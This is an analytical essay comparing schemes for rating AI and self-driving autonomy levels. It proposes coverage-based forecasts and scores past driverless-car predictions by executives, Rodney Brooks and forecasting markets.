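OpenAI showed its staff a different list in July 2024, Bloomberg reported. The first level was chatbots, followed by "reasoners" that would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate, "agents" that would act for a user over several days, "innovators" that would help with invention, and "organisations" that would do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second.

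The same number now has several meanings:

| Number | AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | OpenAI's stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator | Chatbots |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | Reasoners |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | Agents |
| 4 | Expert | Approver | Innovators |
| 5 | Agent | Observer | Organisations |

Depending on the scale, a "Level 3 agent" could be an equal partner or a system that does most of the work and asks its user for advice. Feng and colleagues classify Operator, a 2025 OpenAI product that uses a web browser for its user, as Level 2 on their scale, but it would presumably be stage 3 on OpenAI's list.

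OpenAI's stages imply an order much more strongly than J3016's levels do, because each stage describes a more ambitious kind of system than the one before. The first systems of each kind appeared roughly in that order. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model in late 2024, several companies launched agents over the following months, and by late 2026 AI was proving major theorems.

Judged by reliable performance, the levels did not arrive in order. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led the company's own comparison, still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, scoring 41.3%. AI was doing an innovator's work in mathematics, proving new theorems, before it could dependably do an agent's work for ordinary clients. Someone who read the list as a sequence in 2024 would have expected dependable agents first.

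The forecast "Stage 4 by the end of 2026" is therefore true if one important discovery is enough, but false if a system must first have mastered the earlier stages. Under the looser reading, AlphaFold might also qualify, since it was helping scientists before ChatGPT existed, but OpenAI was presumably thinking of general systems.

### Scoring each domain separately

Other researchers have divided general intelligence into parts and scored each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

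| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A straight line through the totals reaches 100 in 2028 or 2029. Meeting that forecast would require progress in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which did not improve at all between the two models and account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. In mathematics, GPT-5 already had full marks on a test that stops at calculus, so a later model could prove major new theorems without gaining a point.

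Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, because strength in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, because it multiplies the scores together and at least one of them is zero.

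Hendrycks and colleagues also think that workarounds distort forecasts of AGI. A model may compensate for poor memory by rereading a very long document every time, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. They argue that these methods hide the weakness and fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a good reason to test models directly on long projects. When forecasting short tasks, though, a reliable enough workaround brings the task into the operating domain, whether or not it resembles human memory.

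*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of competing claims about AGI, rates the definition highly for specifying the human comparison group. But the definition does not state whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it, which could decide whether a forecast came true.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, rates AI on nine separate scales and does not combine them into a total. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), each scale runs from 1 (long-solved problems) to 5 (every aspect of the human ability). As of November 2024, the OECD's experts rated the state of the art at 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory, and at 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; and robotic intelligence.

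These numbers are less comparable than they look. The experts wrote each scale so that past achievements fell at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones, and the OECD acknowledges that the ratings cluster at 2 and 3 as a result. The ratings also combine different systems, so no single system had the published profile. Creativity was rated 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing system, while language models were typically at 2.

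The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This would be a stricter test than those of Morris and Hendrycks, which leave out physical skills, because two of the OECD scales cover robots and the handling of objects. The OECD planned to update the ratings for the first time in early 2026.

The most useful step for forecasts about work is to compare the ratings with what occupations require. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) does this with a "capability gap" for each occupation. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest where a job needs contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. The measure covers potential exposure over the next five to ten years, and actual effects will also depend on adoption and regulation.

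Google DeepMind has moved towards profiles as well. Three of the "Levels of AGI" researchers also worked on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then report the share of people each system beats in each faculty. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

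So far this is a plan for measurement, and the cognitive profiles that Burnell and colleagues present are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google has launched a public competition to build tests for these abilities (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Burnell and colleagues also say that a cognitive profile cannot replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

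The human comparison group also changed. Morris and colleagues used adults skilled at the task, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could write software better than the median member of that sample and still be worse than almost every professional programmer. A system could therefore count as "better than the median human" years earlier under the second scheme than under the first.

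### One system under every scheme

This section places Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, in each scheme to show what a forecaster could learn from that scheme. The placements below are estimates based on the model's public record.

| Scheme | Likely placement | What a forecaster learns |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging AGI if the tasks are freelance projects; probably Competent or higher if they are written exams | It is a general system, but the level depends on the task list |
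| OpenAI's stages | Stage 3, or stage 4 if helping with a discovery is enough | It can act for a user, with unknown reliability |
| Feng and colleagues | Anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4, depending on the product built on it | How much supervision a given product expects |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost certainly full marks in mathematics; the total depends heavily on memory | Which basic abilities are missing |
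| OECD | No rating of its own, since the scales describe the whole field | Which occupations the field is close to |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten percentiles, once the tests exist | Where it is weaker than most people |

The placements in the top half of the table are quick to state and hard to verify. The schemes in the bottom half need far more testing, but a forecaster could track their results from one model to the next. None of the six would show how often the model can complete a particular company's bookkeeping correctly, so someone would have to measure that directly.

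### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters should stop treating AGI as an event. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed world politics at once. They expect that no particular threshold will stand out for AGI, and that crossing one will have no immediate effect.

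They argue that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. They also separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. An AI might be able to design a medical trial, but it cannot replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let it experiment on patients.

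They then explain why observers disagree about whether a given model is AGI. General capability can arrive all at once, but people have to make it useful one domain at a time, and the gap between the two varies greatly by domain. Someone thinking about web research and someone thinking about unsupervised office work can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If that is right, a single forecast date for AGI averages over the dates for many domains, which may be years apart.

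Burnell and colleagues take the opposite view of AGI's importance. They call it a "critical milestone" and say that a system with all human cognitive capabilities would open up countless applications. The best argument for their view is that governments and companies would like to know that adoption is coming, even though it may take decades, and a test of what a system could do gives earlier notice than employment figures. Some effects also need little adoption, since a theorem can be proved without any industry reorganising first.

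Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that it could cause sudden changes, so they want early warning of it. They argue that AGI is the wrong warning sign, because AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. Hendrycks and colleagues, who do think AGI is worth defining, also distinguish it from AI that can carry out all of AI research ("recursive AI"), AI that can run a major cyberattack and AI that makes human labour obsolete. They give each type its own name and note that particular types may come before or after AGI. A forecaster worried about one of these outcomes can ask about it directly.

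One AGI threshold had legal force. According to the blogger natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*, from 2019 OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to the company's technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. This contradicts the claim that declaring AGI would have no implications for business. In April 2026, the two companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032.

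## What a single scale leaves out

Anyone who has divided the demand for a service into conditions can calculate a system's coverage. A condition is a combination of task and setting, such as a freeway trip in the rain or a standard lease drafted for a tenant. Each condition c has a weight w(c), its share of demand, and the weights add up to 100%. The system succeeds in condition c with probability p(c). Its coverage at reliability r is the total weight of the conditions in which it succeeds at least that often:

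Coverage(r) = sum of w(c) over every condition c where p(c) ≥ r

### A worked example

Suppose three companies run Level 4 vehicles in the same city. Loop is a campus shuttle, Metro is a robotaxi built for city streets, and Express is a robotaxi built for faster roads. The table shows how often each vehicle finishes a trip without human help, including in tests outside its ODD. The numbers are fictional.

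| Condition | Share of trips | Loop | Metro | Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed campus route | 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| City streets, dry, day | 30% | 0% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| City streets, dry, night | 14% | 0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| City streets, rain | 10% | 0% | 99.1% | 94.0% |
| Freeways, dry | 25% | 0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Freeways, rain | 8% | 0% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Rural roads | 7% | 0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
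| Snow or ice on any road | 5% | 0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| **Coverage at 99% reliability** | | **1%** | **55%** | **41%** |

Loop and Metro have the same level, but Metro covers 55 times as much demand.

Metro and Express have no natural ranking. The campus route is the only condition that both master. Metro's coverage is higher because people in this city make more trips on streets than on freeways. For a delivery company with 90% of its trips on freeways and the rest on dry city streets by day, Express would cover 90% of demand and Metro 10%. Their average success rates, weighted by the city's trips, are almost equal, at 96.9% for Metro and 96.2% for Express.

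Suppose a software update raises Metro's success rate on dry freeways from 98.8% to 99.1%. Metro's average rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but its coverage rises from 55% to 80%. If the update had instead raised Metro's success rate in snow from 60% to 90%, the average would have risen by 1.5 points and coverage would not have changed. A forecaster who tracked the average would have thought the snow update mattered more.

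The required reliability matters just as much. Before the update, Metro's coverage was 31% at a required reliability of 99.5% and 80% at 98.5%. The sharp cut-off is a simplification, since a company could pay remote staff to rescue more trips, but a forecast that doesn't state the required reliability could still mean any of these figures.

### When one number is enough

A single number can describe a whole operating domain if every system masters the conditions in the same order. Suppose all pupils learn addition, then the multiplication table, then long division. A teacher who hears that a pupil has mastered two of these skills knows that they are addition and the multiplication table.

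Statisticians call this pattern a Guttman scale, after the social scientist Louis Guttman. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (Guttman, 1998), a set of extracts from a 1944 article, describes a chart with one row for each type of person and one column for each possible answer. If the rows and columns can be sorted so that the marks form a diagonal band, a single variable accounts for all the answers. Guttman called the band "necessary and sufficient", so without it no single variable can account for them all.

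Eight conditions allow 2⁸, or 256, operating domains. A fixed order leaves only nine: none of the conditions, the first, the first two, and so on. A score from 0 to 8 then identifies the domain, and the weights convert it into coverage. If every system's success rates also fall in the same order, the score works at any required reliability. The driving level could not serve as this score because it can stay at 4 as the operating domain expands.

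This gives a test for any single scale: do different systems master conditions in the same order? Testers can list the conditions that each system masters, sort them from the most to the least often mastered, and count the exceptions. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* gives a common measure, the coefficient of reproducibility, which should be at least 0.90:

Reproducibility = 1 − errors / total responses

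Loop and Metro fit the order in the table above. Express has mastered four conditions, so the order predicts that they are the first four. Three of those predictions are wrong, and the order misses three later conditions that Express has mastered, which makes six errors in 24 entries and a reproducibility of 0.75. No other order would do better, because Metro and Express have mastered different sets of four conditions.

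Reproducibility can be high just because nearly every system passes the easy conditions. Loevinger's H corrects for this by comparing the number of errors with the number expected by chance. *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* defines it as 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected errors. If chance would produce 200 errors and testers find 60, H is 0.7. *Development of an international scale of socio-economic position based on household assets* treats 0.3 as the minimum for a weak scale, 0.4 for a medium one and 0.5 for a strong one. Both studies use Mokken scaling, a version of Guttman's idea in which a higher position makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

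Forecasters also need future systems to follow the same order. Today's systems might pass the test because their developers built them in similar ways, so a new design could break the pattern. A better check is to work out the order from older systems and use it to predict which conditions newer ones master.

### Do language models follow one order?

The answer seems to depend on how finely researchers divide the work. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, used the results of 112 language models on 10 benchmarks. For pairs of models, they took the questions that the weaker model answered correctly and calculated the share that the stronger one got wrong. Under a strict order this share would be close to zero, but on two mathematics benchmarks it was well above zero for many pairs. (For Metro and Express it would be 75%.) They also fitted a standard statistical model that gives each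 language model a single ability score. It predicted that nearly all models would be right or nearly all would be wrong on 1,275 of 3,000 questions, but the models agreed unanimously on only 80.

This rules out a strict order of individual questions, but that is a harsh test, because a weak model can get a single question right by luck. A forecaster needs an order for kinds of work, where luck largely averages out. Stable overall scores are not enough to establish one, because they don't show which questions a model answers correctly. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this stability by making short versions of more than 100 benchmarks, which ranked language models in almost the same order as the full versions did. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 767 of the 14,042 questions were enough to estimate a model's full score to within about one percentage point on average.

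The order looks steadier for broad abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest for most systems, while planning actions and keeping track of unseen objects were among the weakest. The systems differed mainly in overall level, which roughly fits a single scale. But a broad ability like language covers many tasks, and a system could master them in an unusual order without changing its profile much. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a single capability score that predicts benchmark results well, states that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

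### ALFUS and its three axes

Robotics engineers ran into the same problem two decades ago. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops to define autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, published the results after 17 workshops. By then the group had replaced "levels of autonomy" as its central concept with "contextual autonomous capability", which has three axes:

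- Human independence: how much of the work the robot does without people, measured partly by the share of mission time in which they intervene.
- Mission complexity: how many subtasks the mission has, for example, and how much planning and teamwork it needs.
- Environmental complexity: the difficulty of the terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and other surroundings.

The group wanted more than one axis because of cases like the washing machine, which needs no help during a wash cycle but which few people would call highly autonomous. An ant and a military robot might both be fully independent but differ enormously in what they can do and where they can do it.

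However, the extra axes did not produce a ranking. A large ground robot can cross wide ditches but not narrow bridges, and a small robot has the opposite problem. The group left open how to compare the two. Under the same-order test, ditches and bridges have no order of difficulty that holds for both robots.

The group considered averaging the three axes into one index, but generally thought this oversimplified. Huang, Messina and Albus score three possible designs on mission, environment and independence: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. All three add up to 15, although the second is for simple missions and the third for simple surroundings. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on AGI tests, identifies two assumptions behind such a total: that a point means the same amount of improvement on every scale, and that a gain on one scale can make up for a failure on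 another. It also notes that a score can predict a specific outcome without measuring a single underlying capability. An index that fails the same-order test might therefore still be useful for a narrow forecast.

Averages can mislead within a single axis too. A robot that plans well but perceives badly may be unable to carry out its plans, so in such cases the group preferred the lower score to the average. It never settled how to weight the measures, and in the meantime gave each a weight of one or zero. The coverage formula bases its weights on demand, so no committee has to agree on them, but someone still has to decide whose demand to count.

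### The Defense Science Board's rejection of levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and urged the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. A task force of the board, which advises the secretary of defense, had reviewed many of the department's own studies of levels and found them of little help to designers.

A mission involves many functions at once, so a drone can be at more than one level of autonomy at the same time. It might hold its course by itself while a person identifies targets. The division of work between person and drone also changes between take-off, flight and landing.

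The task force also objected to using levels as a roadmap. People wrongly took them for steps of increasing difficulty, and developers then built the computer functions that a level seemed to require instead of asking what the people and the machine needed to achieve together. The task force said this led to brittle designs, which needed extra staff to fill the gaps. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that a higher level will reduce the number of people needed.

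The Defense Science Board proposed looking at each design by user (from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander), by phase of the mission, and by trade-off, such as the one between the best performance in expected situations and resilience in unexpected ones. This works well for a design review, but it gives forecasters no quantity to track from year to year. The board was judging levels as a tool for designing and buying systems, so its report is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

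### What domain descriptions cost

Describing the operating domain has its own problems, starting with the number of conditions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) represents a vehicle's possible surroundings as every combination of values for attributes such as road type, speed and the presence of pedestrians. The operational design domain (ODD) is a subset of these combinations. Its description can be short, such as "motorways, no pedestrians, up to 60 kilometres per hour", but ten attributes with four values each produce more than a million combinations.

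Nobody could test every condition. To be 95% confident that a system is at least 99% reliable in one condition, testers need about 300 consecutive trips without a failure. That means about 2,400 trips for the eight conditions in the worked example and about 300 million for a million conditions. Small improvements are even harder to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting Metro's rise from 98.8% to 99.1% at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need roughly 18,000 freeway trips before the update and as many after it.

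Testers therefore have to merge conditions, which hides differences in performance between them. If the table had separated dry freeways into day and night, Metro might already have passed 99% by day. Betz and colleagues consider the full ODD standards valuable for safety approval but unsuitable for comparing systems. Their shorter code keeps the features that differ most between uses or matter most to the technology, and leaves out wind and temperature. Shakeri points out that some standards might include the type of asphalt while others would omit it as too fine a detail. If two companies divide the same city differently, their coverage figures could be impossible to compare.

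Any list of a domain's limits also leaves some out. The NIST group's draft table of soils included clay but had no entry for clay combined with rain. The group noticed that a small robot might cross clay easily until a hard rain made it almost impassable. Heyn and colleagues interviewed engineers, who said that people do not always make clear which of their statements about a system's surroundings are assumptions. Most also wanted a description of the zone just outside the ODD, where a system performs worse but is still safe. Surroundings also change, so a list that is complete today may be incomplete when the forecast resolves.

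### What a domain forecast must name

A forecaster can avoid much of this cost by describing only the part of the domain that matters for a decision. The forecast should name six things, shown here with two invented examples:

| Part | Driving | Drafting contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Paid rides for the public | First drafts of residential leases |
| Conditions | City streets and freeways in Minneapolis, day and night, including falling snow | Ordinary tenancies under Ohio law, from a landlord's written instructions |
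| Reliability | At least 99% of accepted trips reach the requested destination | Lawyers find no serious error in at least 98% of 500 randomly chosen drafts |
| Human help | Nobody on board drives; remote staff advise on at most one trip in 50 and never drive | Nobody edits the draft before the lawyers see it |
| Scale | At least 10,000 trips a week for four weeks | At least 1,000 leases a month |
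| Date | By 31 December 2029 | By 30 June 2028 |

Without a minimum scale, one successful demonstration could make either forecast true. A company could also meet the reliability target by hiring more remote staff if human help were unlimited. ALFUS's ratio of intervention time to mission time is another way to limit that help, and it would distinguish a ten-second answer from ten minutes of guidance.

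The driving example still has a loophole, because a company could keep its success rate high by refusing trips whenever snow began to fall. The forecaster could close it by requiring at least 500 of the trips to take place in falling snow.

A forecaster can combine several forecasts of this kind into a forecast of coverage by multiplying each condition's weight by the probability that the system will reach the required reliability there by the date, and adding the results. Suppose that Metro is certain to keep its original 55%, and has a 70% chance of mastering dry freeways, a 40% chance of mastering wet ones and no chance of mastering anything else. Its expected coverage is 55 + (0.7 × 25) + (0.4 × 8), or 75.7%. The sum is correct even if the same advance would let Metro master both kinds of freeway, but in that case Metro is more likely to cover either all of the freeway demand or none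 of it.

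## Forecasts of driverless cars, by level and by place

For well over a decade, people have published forecasts about driverless cars that include specific dates. Some forecasters named a driving level or promised "full autonomy", and others named a service and a place. Many of those dates have passed, so we can score both kinds of forecast on the same technology.

### The executives' forecasts

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, collected forecasts by industry leaders in 2017 and reviews them in a yearly scorecard. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. None of the 18 had come true. The list has changed over the years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) lists 23 forecasts, 17 of which were already due, and none of those had come true either.

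He took the forecasts from a website, Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, which summarises the wording of each. Only two of its 26 entries mention an SAE level, and both specify Level 4. Ford's head of product development expected Level 4 vehicles on the market by 2020, and the suppliers Delphi and Mobileye planned to sell a Level 4 system in 2019. Most of the others refer to "fully autonomous", "self-driving" or "driverless" cars, so the executives' failures are mainly evidence about forecasts that didn't define any conditions.

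Those words covered very different products. According to Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, Toyota's goal for 2020 was a car that could join and leave a highway and change lanes without the driver's input, while Nissan's was a car that could handle city intersections and heavy traffic. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver could arguably have met Toyota's goal.

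Brooks's score of zero also depends on strict judging. In 2016 General Motors' head of foresight said most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner. In 2019 Waymo began carrying passengers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with no driver in the car. A lenient judge might call that a success, but Brooks did not, because staff watched the cars constantly from a base, rescue crews sometimes brought a driver, and the number of rides was tiny. Even a lenient judge would count the more specific promises as failures. Audi had said its next A8 would drive itself with full autonomy in 2017, and Ford had promised taxi fleets without steering wheels or pedals by 2021.

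The executives gave no probabilities, which makes their forecasts hard to grade. If a reader took "will" to mean 90%, the 18 failures would have an average Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the failures were not independent, because the companies were all working on the same unsolved problem, and one wrong belief about its difficulty could have caused most of the failures.

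### Musk's moving dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast autonomy more often than anyone else on the list. The first two of his forecasts below come from Driverless Future, the next four from a 2019 article in The Ringer that Brooks quotes, and the last from Brooks's 2026 scorecard.

| Made in | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Passengers can sleep and wake up at their destination | 2019 or 2020, plus two or three years for approval |
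| September 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla | 2018, plus one to three years for approval |
| 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | 2017, with approval a year later |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 |
| 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas | About 2019 |
| April 2019 | A million cars in which nobody needs to pay attention | 2020 |
| 2025 | Robotaxis in six more cities, and 500 vehicles in Austin | End of 2025 |

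Between October 2014 and the end of 2015, Elon Musk's estimate of the time until autonomous driving fell from five or six years to about two. For the next few years, he kept saying it was one or two years away. *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution!* (2025), a blog post that lists his promises, treats repeatedly postponed deadlines as a sign of dishonesty, but sincere overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

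In the 2019 forecast, Musk said the car would be so reliable that nobody would need to pay attention. The Ringer told readers this meant Level 5, a car for any road at any time. The description fits Level 4 equally well, because passengers in a Level 4 car may also sleep. Tesla achieved neither level by the end of 2020, so the difference between them did not affect the result, but it would have mattered if Tesla had launched a driverless service in one city.

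Brooks answered with a much more precise forecast. He predicted that on 31 December 2020, no Tesla taxi would be carrying paying members of the public to destinations they chose, on regular streets in ordinary traffic, without a human safety driver. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, was also confident there would be none. They were right, but the forecast was easy to make, because by Brooks's account no company had yet removed its safety staff from cars on public roads.

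Musk's 2025 forecast was equally specific and still failed. He named Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston, but according to Brooks, Tesla's robotaxi service was in none of them by the end of the year. By November Musk had reduced the Austin target from 500 vehicles to about 60, which would have doubled the fleet.

### Forecasting sites and betting markets

Outsiders did better than the executives on a similar question that was just as vaguely worded. In *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, zavaindar (2015) put the question to 198 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. They gave a 35% chance of yes, and the answer was no, so their Brier score was 0.12. They had no cars to sell, and they could express doubt as a number.

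A related Metaculus question was about when each level would be commercially available. In a copy from September 2025, the dates were October 2020 for Level 4, April 2021 for Level 3 and August 2029 for Level 5. Level 4 comes before Level 3. J3016 allows this order, but a reader who treats the levels as steps would not expect it.

Level 5 forecasts have slipped on Manifold, a market where people bet play money. Between January 2025 and March 2026, bettors on *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* lowered the chance from 32% to 16% for 2028 and from 52% to 45% for 2030. The first year with a chance above 50% moved from 2030 to 2031, though the forecast slipped by perhaps half a year over those 14 months. That is much slower than the slip in Musk's forecasts, but the market had only 74 traders.

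Under the definition behind those percentages, the car must be on sale to ordinary consumers in both the United States and Europe, at no more than roughly the price of an expensive car. Service in "select cities" would not count. The market's creator wants the car to be able to travel from a road that isn't on Google Maps to another country, boarding ferries on the way.

Other forecasters put Level 5 much later. S&P Global Mobility (2023), which sells data and forecasts to the car industry, expected it to remain "firmly in the distance" through 2035. The gap between 2029, 2031 and after 2035 must partly reflect disagreement about technology, but some of it probably comes from people imagining different cars. We can't tell how much from the published dates.

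Tesla's launch in Austin in June 2025 allows a closer comparison of wordings, because two markets covered the same event. Polymarket, where people bet real money, defined a launch by who could ride. Fortune (2025) reported that a programme limited to employees or invited testers would not qualify, and neither would a car driving itself from the factory to its buyer. Tesla then did both within a week. Investors celebrated, but bettors put the chance of a qualifying launch in July at less than one in three.

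Bettors on Manifold instead bet on whether Tesla had launched at Level 4 that summer, and their market was still unresolved in March 2026. Tesla had put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. The market's creator argued that a car could need the employee even if the employee never intervened, for example if it would have hit a child who ran into the road. Nobody outside Tesla could check this by watching the cars, whereas Polymarket's bettors could settle their question by finding out whether strangers could get a ride.

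### Brooks's forecasts by place

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own forecasts, which he promised to review every year until 2050. Most of his forecasts about driverless cars specify a kind of service and a kind of place. He dated nearly all of them "no earlier than" a certain year. The table shows how he had scored them by mid-2026.

| Forecast | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
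| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Technically right, but too optimistic |
| Freeway lane where such cars communicate and drive close together | 2024 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, over larger areas, with human drivers at other times | 2025 | Right |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Right, called early |
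| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major US city | 2023 | Right |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Right |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops, in at least part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo appears to have done it, with human help |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |
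| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, but by 2031 | First date right, called early; second open |
| Most US cities do the same in most of their downtown | 2045 | Open |

The original post gives 2022 for taxis with fixed stops, while the later scorecards give 2021. Brooks counts the forecast as right with either date because he does not accept the Chandler service as driverless.

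His post correctly predicted, in broad terms, that companies would start inside digital boundaries, in certain cities and parts of cities, and perhaps only at certain hours and in certain weather. He also expected much slower progress than the industry did.

Brooks was wrong about the order of the steps. He expected driverless taxis to serve fixed stops in 50 cities before any company let passengers choose their own stops in even one. By January 2025, Waymo offered something close to free choice in San Francisco, and it operated in only three cities. It reached ten cities around March 2026, by a Manifold user's count. So a forecaster can assume a false sequence without using levels. Brooks's table at least showed his sequence, so readers could compare it with events.

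Some of the details in Brooks's forecasts made them hard to fail. His ten-city forecast requires taxis that also work with human drivers at other times, which he thought would make sense once sensors were cheap. If Waymo never adopts that plan, a strict reader could say the event hasn't happened even after Waymo has covered the country. Two other forecasts, that special freeway lanes and self-parking garages wouldn't arrive early, came true because the industry lost interest in them. In 2022 Brooks wondered whether he deserved any credit for those two.

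### One-sided forecasts

A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" assigns a low probability to the event happening before 2028 but doesn't specify when, or whether, it will happen after that. The forecast is therefore right if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who had entered "no earlier than 2100" in every row of the table would have made no mistakes so far, except perhaps about the taxis that Waymo now runs.

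A "no earlier than" forecast can be correct and still be a poor guide for planning, as Brooks's forecast for electric cars shows. He wrote that they would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he counts the forecast as right, but he also says he was "way too optimistic". A battery supplier who had planned for 30% in 2027 would have lost a great deal of money.

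Only one of Brooks's driverless-car forecasts also has a latest date. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now thinks this forecast is in "grave danger" of failing, because no city except possibly Singapore has considered such a ban.

The executives' forecasts were one-sided in the opposite direction, since a forecast that something will happen "by 2020" fails only if it hasn't happened by then. When a technology arrives late, nearly all "by" forecasts fail and nearly all "no earlier than" forecasts succeed, whether they are about levels or places. Delay alone could therefore explain most of the difference between the executives' record and Brooks's.

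### Remote assistance and the 2032 forecast

The forecast of driverless taxis that let riders choose their stops is the most informative test of Brooks's table, because it is the one where he may have set the date too late. He compared the service he was forecasting to Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had forecast.

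Brooks nevertheless declined to mark the forecast wrong, and instead created a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases in which companies appear to have delivered something but relied on people to do it. He counts three groups of people who support each Waymo. Customer agents take passengers' calls, remote staff can tell the car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers shut doors that passengers left open. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house.

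A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that the remote staff matter. Waymo's cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm, which a taxi driver would not need to do. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests had caused delays. Stationary Waymos blocked intersections, and the company paused its service.

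There are two good objections to his scoring. First, he argues that a service with remote helpers is less than Level 4, but J3016 allows remote assistance at Level 4 as long as the helpers do not drive. Second, he didn't mention remote help in his 2018 taxi forecast. A year later he added that there must be no human in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", which would rule out remote driving but not necessarily advice. However, he did write in the original post that his milestones meant "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. He could have used that to defend the 2032 forecast, since Waymo's annual revenue of about $350 million doesn't show that the service is profitable.

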